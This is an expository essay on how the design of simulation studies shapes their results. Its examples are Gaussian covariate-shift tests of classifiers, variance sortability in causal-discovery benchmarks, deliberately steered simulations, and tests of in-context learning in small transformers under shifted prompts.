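A decision tree has no thresholds beyond the outermost training points, so its prediction stays the same however far an input moves past them. Scikit-learn's documentation page *Decision Trees* describes the predictions as piecewise constant and therefore "not good at extrapolation". In this test the true label also stays constant, so the forest's usual weakness at extrapolation doesn't reduce its accuracy.

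The shape of the boundary also helps the forest. Under the tanh rule, the boundary for positive x₁ is the horizontal line x₂ = 0. A tree can represent this line with one threshold on x₂, placed using all of the roughly 10,000 training points with positive x₁. Nearest neighbours also repeats the labels at the edge of the data, but it relies on the few training points far out. It lost 3.45% in experiment 1.1, while the forest lost 0.11%.

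Logistic regression has a different problem because it fits a single line, while the true boundary is flat on the right and sloped on the left, where it follows x₂ = −x₁/4. The best single line has about half that slope. At x₁ = 3 it lies roughly 0.28 below the true boundary, which puts about 11% of the translated points on the wrong side. This matches the paper's accuracy of about 89%.

Moving the data the other way would be a harder test for the forest. Suppose a forest has learned the rule perfectly as far as x₁ = −3, where the training data nearly run out, and repeats its last prediction beyond that. After a translation by (−3, 0), half of the test points lie beyond this limit, and the forest would misclassify about 2.6% of all test points under the tanh rule and about 13% under the sine rule. The same idealised forest would misclassify almost none after a translation by (3, 0). Logistic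 regression would still do worse under the tanh rule, misclassifying about 8%, so part of the forest's lead is real and comes from its ability to follow a bend that a straight line can't.

This kind of rule comes from an older experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, which moved the data into the difficult area. Their rule included the term min(0, x₂). They centred the training clouds at x₂ = 3, where the term is nearly always zero, and the test clouds at x₂ = −1, where it is usually nonzero, and described the task as an extrapolation problem. Bayram and Ahmed's translations along the first axis do the opposite, moving the data from an area where the term matters half the time to one where it hardly ever matters.

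The four-dimensional results fit this explanation. The translation there doesn't change x₁, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the other three inputs, so the boundary is at an angle to their axes. A tree can only approximate such a boundary in steps parallel to the axes. In experiment 2.1 the forest lost 4.41%, while logistic regression lost 0.24%. The paper suggests that forests do worse in four dimensions because each split considers only a random subset of the inputs. But the default subset size is the square root of the number of inputs, rounded down, so each split considers half the inputs in both cases (one of two, or two of four). The subsets therefore don't obviously explain the difference.

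Random forests came last in a simulation with a different kind of rule. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) tested methods for predicting a number outside the range of the training data. The number was 4·sign(x₁)√|x₁| + x₂³/20, plus noise. They drew 1,000 training points from a t-distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has more extreme values. Then they shifted the mean of x₂, increased the variance, or introduced a correlation of 80%.

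The ordinary forest had the largest error under all three shifts. A variant that extrapolates in a straight line did much better, and two methods designed for extrapolation did better still. Buriticá and Engelke attribute the forest's poor result to its constant predictions outside the training data. The comparison with classification is not exact, because a constant prediction causes larger errors when the target is a number that keeps growing than when it is a class. Still, the result shows how much the ranking depends on what the true rule does beyond the training data.

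### The results appear to be in the wrong order

The published results of the two-dimensional experiments do not match the experiments as described. Logistic regression's accuracy before any shift is about 98% in experiments 1.1 to 1.6 and about 82% in experiments 1.7 to 1.12. The training distribution is the same throughout, and the tanh and sine rules supposedly alternate, so the accuracy should alternate too. A straight boundary can get about 98% of points right under the tanh rule and roughly 82% under the sine rule. The first six results therefore seem to belong to the tanh rule and the last six to the sine rule.

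The scores after the shift make it possible to check which shift belongs to which result. The F-score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds. If E is the error rate and F the F-score, then the share of all test points that are correctly identified positives is

(E/(1 − F) − E)/2.

In experiment 1.5, logistic regression had an accuracy of 94.4% and an F-score of 0.9643, which implies that about 76% of the test points were positive. The stated shift doubles the first axis, which would make only 43% positive under the tanh rule. Scaling by √3 and √2 and then translating by (3, 1) would give 76%. Similar checks on other rows also support the conclusion that the results list all six shifts under the tanh rule, then the same six under the sine rule. The four-dimensional results, however, alternate between the two rules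 as described.

The next table rearranges the accuracy losses accordingly, with the tanh rule first in each pair. Its second column gives the size of each shift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Shift | Size (nats) | Forest, % lost | Support vector machine, % lost | Logistic regression, % lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate by (3, 0) | 4.5 | 0.11 / 0.42 | 1.34 / 4.33 | 8.72 / 8.12 |
| Translate by (3, 1) | 5.0 | 0.12 / 0.84 | 3.65 / 5.84 | 3.36 / 22.45 |
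| Scale by 2 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.52 / 1.38 | 1.10 / 2.04 | 2.23 / 9.56 |
| Scale by √3 and √2 | 0.6 | 0.13 / 1.63 | 0.30 / 2.34 | 0.69 / 18.08 |
| Scale by √3 and √2, translate by (3, 1) | 5.6 | 0.10 / 0.22 | 12.64 / 14.26 | 3.44 / 25.62 |
| Scale by 2 and √3, rotate, translate by (4, −1) | 9.8 | 0.16 / 2.07 | 11.39 / 26.31 | 5.33 / 35.10 |

The new order reverses one of the paper's conclusions. Bayram and Ahmed found the support vector machine more vulnerable to scaling than to translation, and attributed this to how scaling changes the spread of the points. In the rearranged table, scaling alone lowers the machine's performance by at most 2.3%, while translation alone lowers it by up to 5.8%.

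Under the sine rule, the forest lost 0.42% after a translation of 4.5 nats and 1.63% after a scaling of only 0.6 nats. Scaling probably caused the larger loss because it leaves half of the points at negative x₁, where the label depends on both inputs and the stripes are slanted.

The forest's largest loss, in the last experiment, occurs because the sine rule changes sign at x₂ = −4.71, lower than any of the 20,000 training points is likely to be. About 2.4% of the shifted points lie below that line. A forest that gives them the label it learned for the lowest training points gets nearly all of them wrong, an error close to the 2.07% it lost.

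The forest's scores in experiment 1.5 are hard to reconcile with logistic regression's. The forest's accuracy and F-score were both 0.9988, which is possible only if between 46% and 54% of the test points were positive. Logistic regression's scores require at least 75%, so the two classifiers can't have been tested on the same points unless one of the scores is a misprint. An accuracy near 100% is still plausible for the forest, because most of the shifted points have positive x₁. Bayram and Ahmed did not publish the data sets but offer them on request, so someone could check.

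### Labels without noise

The accuracies near 100% suggest that the labels were not drawn at random from the probabilities given by the labelling rules. Random draws could give a point near the boundary either label, so even a perfect model would be wrong on about 7% of the training distribution under the tanh rule and about 18% under the sine rule. Yet the forest scored 99.98% or more in some experiments with the tanh rule and 99.5% with the sine rule.

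The labels were therefore probably thresholded, so that every point with a probability above one half became positive and every other point negative. Thresholding still leaves a covariate shift, but it makes the task easier for methods that follow their training data closely, including forests of fully grown trees. If the labels were drawn at random, such trees would also learn the 7% of labels that go against the rule, and the vote would remove only part of that noise. Sugiyama and colleagues did draw their labels at random, and their linear classifier had an average error of 9.0% even with the best possible setting.

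### A coin flip can be the most robust classifier

The paper marks the lowest degradation rate in each experiment with a star. In experiment 2.2, logistic regression gets the star for accuracy, having scored 50.02% before the shift and 49.82% after it. A straight boundary can't separate narrow stripes, so its accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall. The random forest's accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%, which was still far higher than logistic regression's, but its degradation rate was 14.42%, compared with 0.40% for logistic regression.

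Bayram and Ahmed recognise part of this problem but still award the stars. They note that logistic regression and naive Bayes have low rates under the complex rules because both classifiers performed poorly to begin with.

The rate is even less meaningful for scores that can be close to zero. In the same experiment, logistic regression's Matthews correlation fell from 0.0053 to 0.0004, a degradation rate of 92%, even though both values are about as good as guessing. Naive Bayes had a degradation rate of 101% in experiment 1.12 because its correlation became slightly negative.

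Ranked by accuracy after the shift, the forest still comes first in all the two-dimensional experiments. In four dimensions, it also moves narrowly ahead of nearest neighbours in experiments 2.2 and 2.4, where both had ranked below two classifiers that did no better than chance when the measure was degradation rate. But under the four-dimensional tanh rule, logistic regression is still more accurate than the forest after the translation, at 96.6% against 93.4%. The flaw in degradation rate therefore doesn't explain the forest's success, and it sometimes lowers the forest's rank.

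### Unequal shifts and a rotation that does little

All five classifiers did worst in two dimensions when the shift combined translation, scaling and rotation. At 9.8 nats, this was also by far the largest shift, about twelve times the size of doubling one axis. The experiments change the kind of shift and its size together, so they can't show whether combining shifts does more harm than size alone would explain. The four-dimensional shifts are closer in size, at 3.0 nats for the translation, 1.2 for the scaling and 4.2 for the combination.

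Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the same divergence between training and test sessions of brain-signal recordings. Their 14 estimates ranged from 0.43 to 9.23 nats, and 12 were below 3. Most of the two-dimensional tests with a translation therefore have larger divergences than most of these real shifts, although the recordings had two to six inputs and the estimates assumed Gaussian distributions.

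The experiments barely test rotation, although it is one of the listed transformations. They never apply it alone or repeat a shift with and without it, so none of the losses can be attributed to it. The distribution is nearly round before rotation, so the resulting correlation is only 0.14 in two dimensions and 0.2 in four. Rotation also adds nothing to the Kullback–Leibler measure, because it changes neither the total variance nor the determinant of the covariance matrix, and the translation is applied afterwards.

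### Default settings and the case for synthetic data

One of the two limits Bayram and Ahmed discuss is their use of default settings. They accept that other settings would give different results, but "argue that the concluding remarks would be the same". They did not test this, and list the effect of settings as future work, along with real data and deep learning.

There is good reason to doubt it for the support vector machine. Its default kernel in scikit-learn measures similarity to a training point as exp(−γ·distance²), and for a two-dimensional standard Gaussian γ is about ½. At a distance of 3 the similarity is only about 1%. Far from all the training points, all the similarities are close to zero and the classifier predicts the same class everywhere. This probably explains its large losses under the combined shifts, which send many points far out on both sides of the boundary. Under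 the four-dimensional sine rule it scored only about 76% before any shift, while nearest neighbours reached 90%. A narrower kernel would probably have followed the stripes better.

Default settings generally favour forests. *To tune or not to tune?* (2021) compared 500 settings of each algorithm on each of 200 data sets. Support vector machines were among the algorithms whose performance varied most, while random forests and single decision trees varied least. For support vector machines, *Tunability* (2018) found the biggest gains from choosing the kernel and its parameters, including γ. For forests, *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (2018) cites a small average improvement of 0.010 over 38 data sets, on a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. These studies measure performance without a deliberate shift, so they show only that the classifiers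 did not start on equal terms. Tuning might change robustness by more or less than it changes performance on unshifted data.

The other limit is the synthetic data, which Bayram and Ahmed admit may not resemble real settings. They argue that real data sets carry no record of what changed and often have unknown underlying distributions, whereas the type of shift in a generated data set is known. They add that research on changing environments uses synthetic data widely. The first argument is stronger, and the errors in their own results illustrate it. A reader can calculate that a certain shift should make 43% of the labels positive and then notice that the reported scores are possible only if 76% are positive, a check nobody could make with hospital records.

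### How to repair the test

A better version of the test would first make the shifts equal in divergence. One nat is a reasonable choice, given the brain-signal data. For a standard Gaussian, translating by 1.41 or stretching one axis by a factor of 2.12 produces a shift of one nat. A rotation needs a training cloud that is already stretched. If the variances along the cloud's two axes are in the ratio 5.83 to 1, rotating it by 45 degrees also produces a shift of one nat. All three tests can start from this stretched cloud if translations are measured in its standard deviations. Equal divergence does not guarantee equal difficulty, so the test should cover several sizes of shift and move the data in opposite directions.

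The labelling rule should also have a random orientation, so that on average the boundary favours neither the axes nor any direction of shift. The experimenter can draw a random rotation matrix Q, replace x with Qx in the rule, and repeat this many times. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) applies a similar check to real tables by rotating their columns at random. It concludes that tree-based models owe part of their advantage to data whose individual columns carry meaning that mixing the columns distorts.

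A test that uses only randomly oriented rules could underrate forests, because in a real table a threshold on age or blood pressure may be the right kind of rule. Reporting results for both axis-aligned and randomly oriented rules would show how much of a classifier's robustness depends on alignment.

The experimenter should try the same number of settings for each classifier and choose among them using only training data. Choosing with the shifted data would tune the models to the shift that is meant to test them.

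The results should include the accuracy before and after the shift, and the best accuracy that any model could achieve on each distribution. The experimenter can calculate the best accuracy because they know the rule, and it can change considerably. Suppose the labels are random draws from the two-dimensional tanh rule and the shift doubles the spread of x₂. Fewer points then lie near the boundary, and the unavoidable error falls from about 6.7% to 3.4%. A classifier whose accuracy stayed the same would have a degradation rate of zero, even though it would be further from the best possible accuracy than before.

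Finally, each experiment needs repeating with new training and test samples, because the paper gives only one figure per result and no measure of its variation. In experiment 1.4, the random forest missed first place because it lost 0.13% of its accuracy and naive Bayes lost 0.11%, a difference of about four test points in 20,000.

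## How else can the design of a simulation decide its result?

In the Gaussian test where random forests performed best, the labelling rules happened to suit decision trees. A similar accident affected much of causal discovery, a field that develops algorithms for working out from data which variables cause which. In 2021 three researchers found that sorting the variables by variance worked about as well as some leading algorithms on the field's usual simulated data.

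### Sorting variables by variance

Researchers in causal discovery rarely have real data with a known causal structure, so they simulate it. A program draws a random graph of arrows from causes to effects and gives each arrow a random weight, commonly between 0.5 and 2 in size and either positive or negative. It then computes each variable as the weighted sum of its causes plus some noise. The algorithm receives only the data and has to recover the arrows.

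Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this recipe gives away the order of the causes. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows that never form a loop.) Take a chain of three variables:

x₁ = n₁, x₂ = x₁ + n₂, x₃ = 2x₂ + n₃,

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are independent noise terms with variance 1. The variances of the three variables are 1, 1 + 1 = 2, and 2² × 2 + 1 = 9. Each variable inherits variance from its cause and adds noise of its own, so the variance grows along the chain unless the weights are small. Someone who knew nothing about causation could sort the variables by variance and get the right order.

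Several algorithms benefit from this pattern, although nobody designed them to. NOTEARS, published in 2018, looks for the graph with the smallest squared error, which is the total variance left over after predicting each variable from its supposed causes. For x₁ and x₂ alone, the correct arrow leaves 1 + 1 = 2 and the reversed arrow leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so NOTEARS chooses the correct one. If someone records x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100, the correct arrow leaves 101, the reversed arrow leaves 52, and NOTEARS chooses the reversed one. If the researcher standardizes the data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation, both arrows leave 1.5, so squared error can't be used to choose between them.

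Reisach and colleagues measured the pattern as the share of causal paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A share of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the causal order. The share averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in common non-linear ones. Their deliberately simple method sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on those before it. On raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a later algorithm of the same type. On standardized data, it did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS became far less accurate. For three-variable chains, sorting by variance found the right direction 97.5% of the time on raw data and 50.05% on standardized data.

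They also tested the algorithms on a real protein-signalling data set with 11 variables. The variance measure was 0.57, close to chance, and most of the algorithms did about as well as a random ordering or a graph with no arrows.

They advise reporting the simple method's score in every benchmark, which would show how much of the task a trivial rule can solve. This score could also be reported for Gaussian shift tests. In the test that random forests won, the rule "positive if x₂ is above zero" would be about 96% accurate on the training distribution and almost perfect after the translation by (3, 0), if the labels contain no noise.

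### A dispute about the cause

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, accept that these algorithms do badly on standardized data but dispute the reason. They construct a three-variable system in which variance rises at every step of the causal order, but a graph with one arrow reversed has a smaller squared error (1.92) than the true graph (2.00). Ng and Zhang had previously helped to develop GOLEM.

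Their alternative explanation is that least squares is guaranteed to find the true graph only when the noise has nearly the same variance in every variable. Standardizing the data breaks this condition. In the chain above, it changes the noise variances from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 1/2 and 1/9. In one 50-variable setting that Reisach and colleagues had used, the largest noise variance after standardizing was on average about 2,079 times the smallest.

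The counterexample shows that rising variance alone doesn't guarantee success. But this dispute matters more for repairing the algorithms than for interpreting the benchmarks, because the generator also produced the similar noise variances, which a real data set in mixed units is unlikely to have.

Ng and colleagues also found that the usual set-up helps algorithms that delete weak arrows. NOTEARS and several later algorithms delete every arrow whose estimated weight is below 0.3, which is fairly safe when no true weight is below 0.5. When the true weights were a half or a quarter of their usual size, the same threshold deleted real arrows, even with a million data points.

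### What standardizing leaves behind

Standardizing the data removes only part of the pattern. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between x₁ and x₂ and 0.94 between x₂ and x₃, and standardizing doesn't change correlations. The correlations rise along the chain because noise makes up a smaller share of each later variable. By choosing the direction in which the correlations grow, Reisach and colleagues could guess the direction of standardized chains correctly 73% of the time with three variables and 97% of the time with ten.

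*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) extended this to whole graphs by sorting variables by R², the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can predict. R² is an imperfect guide to causal order because effects also help to predict their causes. In the three-variable chain, the values are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.89, so sorting would swap the last two. Still, the method matched or beat established algorithms on standardized simulated data in which R² strongly tended to rise from cause to effect. The protein data also showed this pattern fairly strongly (0.82, where 0.5 is chance), but no method did particularly well on them.

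Another repair changes the generator. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, standardize each variable before using it to generate the next one. In a chain where the first link has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, the usual generator still produces rising correlations, 0.89 and then 0.91. With the repair, the correlations are 0.89 and 0.71, so they reflect each link's strength rather than its position.

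In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025), Herman, Wahl and colleagues found that even this repair produces a reversed R² pattern in graphs with many arrows, and that several other repairs also overcorrect. They propose a new generator and argue that realistic data should have a mild reversed pattern, but there is little real evidence on this. The two real systems they cite from *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024), a set of river flows and a laboratory device with controllable causes, lie at opposite extremes. It therefore seems safer to test algorithms at several strengths of the pattern than to treat one generator as the realistic one.

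### How to make a useless method win

The causal-discovery benchmarks favoured certain algorithms by accident. Researchers can also steer a simulation towards the result they hope for, often without realizing it. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) demonstrated this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* by deliberately steering a simulation to favour a prediction method that they had invented for the purpose and expected to have no advantage.

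Pawel and colleagues' method, AINET, is a variant of the elastic net, a form of regression that penalizes large weights. AINET adjusts the penalty on each input according to that input's importance in a random forest. They first published a protocol with 128 scenarios, all with Gaussian inputs and yes-or-no outcomes. When they followed it, AINET performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression.

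Then they altered the data so that only a few inputs mattered and one effect was non-linear, which let AINET beat logistic regression in some scenarios. The elastic net still did about as well as AINET, so they dropped it from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the scenarios with little data per input, where AINET looked best. AINET now appeared to improve on established methods, although none of the results were made up.

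The authors also had a plausible excuse for each change. The remaining competitors still included a simpler method, a more flexible one and one of similar flexibility. Journals ask for concise results, and the authors could say that they had designed AINET for data with many inputs. Pawel and colleagues list many other ways to get the same effect, such as tuning one's own method while leaving competitors at their default settings, switching to a different performance score, or trying random seeds until one gives a good result.

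Their main remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before running the study and recording the date and reason for any later change. They also recommend hiding the names of the methods from whoever analyses the results, having one group generate the data and another analyse them, and working with researchers who know the competing methods. They add that reviewers should ask for conditions in which a new method fails.

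They admit that preregistration may work less well for simulations than for clinical trials. A trial is slow and expensive, but a researcher can rerun a simulation privately until it gives the desired result and only then register the plan. Preregistration also would not have exposed the variance pattern in causal discovery, because researchers can specify a flawed generator in advance and follow the plan exactly.

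*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes collecting existing methods, data generators and performance measures in one shared benchmark, introducing new ones separately, and continually updating the results. At present, a paper that introduces a method usually also chooses the generators and measures for testing it. One paper may compare method B with method A, and another may compare method C with method A on different data, so readers can't tell whether B is better than C.

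A shared benchmark would make it harder to tailor a test to one's own method. It would not remove a flaw that all the generators share, and many causal discovery papers did share one, so the benchmark would still need to include trivial methods such as variance sorting.

### Fitting the simulation to real data

Another possible remedy is to make the simulation resemble the data the researcher wants to analyse. In *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018) tested this on an economics problem where the answer was already known from an experiment.

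In the 1970s, a job-training programme in the United States chose its participants at random from eligible applicants. Comparing their earnings with those of the rejected applicants gives an effect of $1,794. Economists usually lack such an experiment and must compare participants with people from a general survey, who differ in age, education and past earnings. Many estimators try to correct for these differences, but it is hard to know which one to trust.

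Economists had suggested two kinds of simulation for choosing an estimator. A placebo simulation takes only untreated people and labels some as treated, so the true effect is zero. A structured simulation fits probability distributions to the real data and draws artificial people from them. In both cases, the researcher picks the estimator that comes closest to the known answer.

Advani and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 2,000 people each, ran both simulations on every sample, and checked which of seven estimators each simulation would lead a researcher to choose. They compared the results with those from the bootstrap, which resamples the original data. They also repeated the study with the rejected applicants in place of the participants, because the true effect for rejected applicants is exactly zero. Finally, they repeated it with a constructed population that satisfies the estimators'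 main assumption.

The table gives the extra error from following each recommendation instead of using the best estimator. Picking an estimator at random scores 100, and lower is better.

| Data | Error measure | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Bias | 259 | 318 | 85 |
| Participants | Mean squared error | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Rejected applicants | Bias | 159 | 219 | 55 |
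| Rejected applicants | Mean squared error | 24 | 34 | 18 |
| Constructed population | Bias | 114 | 128 | 186 |
| Constructed population | Mean squared error | 38 | 13 | 40 |

In all three studies, both simulations were worse than a random choice at finding the estimator with the least bias. They did much better on mean squared error, which combines bias with variance, because they reproduced the variances well. But the bootstrap did better still on both versions of the real data, and it requires fewer decisions from the researcher.

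An artificial example in the same paper helps explain the failures. When outcomes varied more among treated people than untreated people, the placebo simulation identified the better of two estimators in only 1.9% of samples, and the structured simulation did so in 3.0%. When outcomes varied equally in both groups, the figures were 97.6% and 100%. The placebo simulation builds its "treated" group from untreated people, so it can't reproduce features found only in treated people. A simulation can copy most features of a data set and still rank the methods in the wrong order if it misses the feature that determines which method is better.

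A Gaussian test with the mean and covariance of a hospital's records could still rank classifiers wrongly, because the ranking also depends on the labelling rule. Advani and colleagues recommend varying a simulation's settings, such as the sample size, to learn which ones change the ranking. Their evidence comes mainly from one training programme, so fitted simulations may work better for choosing classifiers elsewhere.

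### What simulation can do that real data can't

Most of the evidence against these simulations comes from other simulations. Reisach and colleagues could link the algorithms' failure to the scale of the data because they changed only the scale. They could also repeat the comparison on fresh data to check that a difference wasn't due to chance, and they knew the true graph. For the protein data, which have 11 variables, there is only a graph that researchers agree on, and Ormaniec and colleagues note that few real data sets have even that.

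Real benchmarks contain arbitrary choices too. The choice to record a weight in grams or kilograms can reverse an arrow in a graph that NOTEARS produces. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers can also select competitors, scores and results when they compare methods on real data. In the job-training study, the smallest bias of any estimator was $16 with the participants and $954 with the rejected applicants, although both groups were real people from the same programme. Someone who had only the first data set would have thought much better of the estimators than someone who had only the second.

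## What have tests with Gaussian inputs shown about transformers?

Transformers are the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. When researchers train a small transformer from scratch on simulated data, they can calculate how far a new prompt departs from that data. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its training data covers a large part of the internet. Experiments with small transformers usually study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a prompt could contain three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review for the model to label.

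In the simulated version, each prompt is a small regression problem:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query.

The inputs usually come from N(0, I), often in 20 dimensions. For each prompt, a program draws a new weight vector w, called the task, and computes the labels as y = wᵀx, sometimes with added noise. The transformer trains on millions of these prompts and learns to predict the label of the query. Because w changes with each prompt, the model has to infer w from the examples.

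The baseline is least squares, which in 20 dimensions recovers w exactly from 20 noiseless examples, however widely the inputs are spread. Garg and colleagues, who began this line of research in 2022, found that trained transformers make almost the same predictions as least squares on unshifted prompts. Researchers can use shifted prompts to test whether a transformer has learned a general method or one that works only on its training distribution.

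For an ordinary model, a new w would be a conditional shift. An in-context learner's input is the whole prompt, which includes examples from which it can infer the new w. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore treat a change of task as a special kind of covariate shift. This treatment is exact only if the examples determine w. In 20 dimensions, three examples are too few to determine it, so the best guess depends on which tasks are common.

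### A fixed inverse in the weights

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analysed a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the operation that combines information from different parts of a prompt. In this layer, it multiplies each example's label by a score for how well the example's input matches the query, then averages the results. (Ordinary attention also makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1.) Zhang and colleagues proved that, from a suitable starting point, training on long prompts leads to approximately this prediction:

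ŷ = average over the examples of yᵢ · (xᵢᵀ Σ_train⁻¹ x_query),

where Σ_train is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Since yᵢ = xᵢᵀw, a long test prompt gives

ŷ ≈ x_queryᵀ Σ_train⁻¹ E[xxᵀ] w,

where E[xxᵀ] is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs in that prompt. If those inputs come from the training distribution, this average equals Σ_train, the two matrices cancel, and the prediction is correct. Least squares also uses an inverse, but it calculates the inverse from the prompt's own inputs, so the matrices always cancel. The linear layer's inverse stops changing when training ends.

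The formula does not depend on how w was drawn, so the layer works on any task. The query can also come from a different distribution, as long as the examples still come from the training distribution. But if the examples' inputs are c times as large as in training, the predictions are c² times as large as they should be. The table extends this calculation to other shifts, for a layer trained on N(0, I) with two inputs.

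| Inputs in the test prompt | Prediction (correct value: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) |
|---|---|
| N(0, I), as in training | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ |
| Rotated by any angle | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ |
| First axis doubled | 4w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ |
| Both axes doubled | 4w₁x₁ + 4w₂x₂ |
| Translated by (3, 0) | 10w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ |

Once both axes are stretched by more than √2, the layer does worse than a model that always predicts zero. Rotation is harmless here only because the training inputs have equal variance in every direction. If they instead have variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes, and the test distribution is rotated by 90 degrees, the layer uses a quarter of the correct first weight and four times the correct second weight.

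The weights also depend on the length of the training prompts. With 20 inputs of variance 1 and 40 examples per training prompt, the layer's predictions are about a third too small, even on a very long prompt with no shift.

Zhang and colleagues showed that varying the covariance during training doesn't fix the single layer's failure. They drew each input's variance from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. No single matrix can be the inverse of many covariance matrices, so training produces a compromise, one third of the identity matrix. The prediction is then correct only in directions with a variance of 3, and on average it is a third of the correct value.

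Classification has a similar limitation. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single linear layer can learn to tell two Gaussian clouds apart from labelled examples. This layer too stores the inverse of the training covariance, and the guarantee assumes the same covariance at test time. By the paper's formula, doubling every input would multiply the log-odds by 4. The predicted class would stay the same, but the layer would give a probability of 98% where the correct one is 73%. A change in the clouds' shape could also move the boundary between the classes.

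### What deeper transformers can tolerate

Later layers in a deeper transformer can correct the errors of earlier ones, so the model need not rely on one stored inverse. One way to do this is gradient descent, which starts from a guess of zero for w and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error on the prompt's examples. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. The single layer trained on N(0, I) is equivalent to one step with η = 1, which removes all the error at a variance of 1 but overshoots at a variance of 4 and triples its size. Twenty steps with η = 0.25 would remove over 99% of the error for any variance between about 0.83 and 7.1, but at a variance of 9 they would multiply the error by about 87. A model that worked this way would tolerate moderate rescaling and then fail abruptly. Whether trained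 transformers work this way is disputed, and Goddard and colleagues cite papers arguing for gradient descent and one arguing for a faster method.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) tests the value of repetition by training a linear transformer to apply its layer several times before answering. Training with more repetitions improves the model's predictions on shifted prompts, even when its error on unshifted prompts is already zero.

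Zhang and colleagues also tested transformers with the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. One set of models was trained on 20-dimensional inputs from N(0, I), and another on prompts of the same dimension with randomly varied variances. Unlike the single linear layer, the models trained on N(0, I) performed well with the random variances, but they failed when those variances were multiplied by 4 or 9. The models trained on varied inputs did better at high variances but were still less accurate than least squares at a factor of 9.

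In these experiments, error also spiked whenever the test prompt was longer than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspected the position encodings, which tell the model where each item is in the prompt, because training never adjusts the encodings for later positions. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) found support for this by training models on prompts of up to 44 examples and testing them on up to 100. Past 44 examples, performance dropped sharply with the usual encodings but stayed close to the best possible without them. A researcher who changes the inputs and the prompt length together could therefore easily attribute the error to the wrong change.

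Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on varied inputs, using eight dimensions and drawing each variance uniformly between 0 and 2. They then tested four kinds of prompt outside this range. In the first, every variance was 4. In the second and third, the variances fell across the dimensions from 8 to 1 and from 8 to 0.125. The fourth randomly rotated the distribution with variances from 8 to 1, which introduced correlations absent from the training inputs. In all four tests, the models made smaller errors than models trained only on N(0, I). This is encouraging evidence for varied training, but the errors could still be large, because the models trained only on N(0, I) cope badly with such inputs.

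In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on a different kind of task, in which each prompt's w came from a fixed list, with 5 or 20 entries in some experiments. The best method for this task averages the w's on the list, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The transformers came close to this method on unshifted prompts.

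When Pathak and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 0.33, 0.5 or 2, the transformers coped "to some extent", but not with much larger shifts (the largest factor tested was 3). The best method was less sensitive to this rescaling, so the transformers had not fully learned that method. The transformers were also fairly sensitive to rescaling of the weight vectors, but so was the best method, because its list of weight vectors from training no longer included the correct one. Rescaling the weights would therefore affect any model that relied on that list, whereas the extra sensitivity to rescaled inputs is a defect in what the transformers learned.

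Such tests remain in use. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) tests four shifts, including rescaled inputs and queries with three times the usual standard deviation. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) gives a theory in which attention reads the inputs' covariance from a long prompt, and includes a regression experiment where each task has a different random covariance.

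### Rotating the tasks

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) rotate the tasks but not the inputs, which always follow N(0, I).

The training tasks lie in a subspace, a flat slice of the space of all weight vectors. In three dimensions, this could be a line or a plane through the origin. Suppose the subspace has r dimensions, and call a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans it U_s. A second subspace of the same size, U_⊥, is perpendicular to the first. The test tasks come from a subspace between the two:

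U_t = U_s cos θ + U_⊥ sin θ.

At θ = 0 the test tasks resemble the training tasks, and at 90 degrees they have no component in common with them.

Kwon and colleagues first train a single linear-attention layer on U_s alone. With very long prompts, the layer learns to estimate w and then project it onto U_s, discarding anything outside. A test task at angle θ loses a share sin²θ of its squared length. The average squared length is r, so the expected squared error is

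r sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30 degrees, 2.5 at 45 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the layer does no better than always predicting zero. Longer prompts don't help, although least squares would solve the same problem exactly from 20 examples in 20 dimensions.

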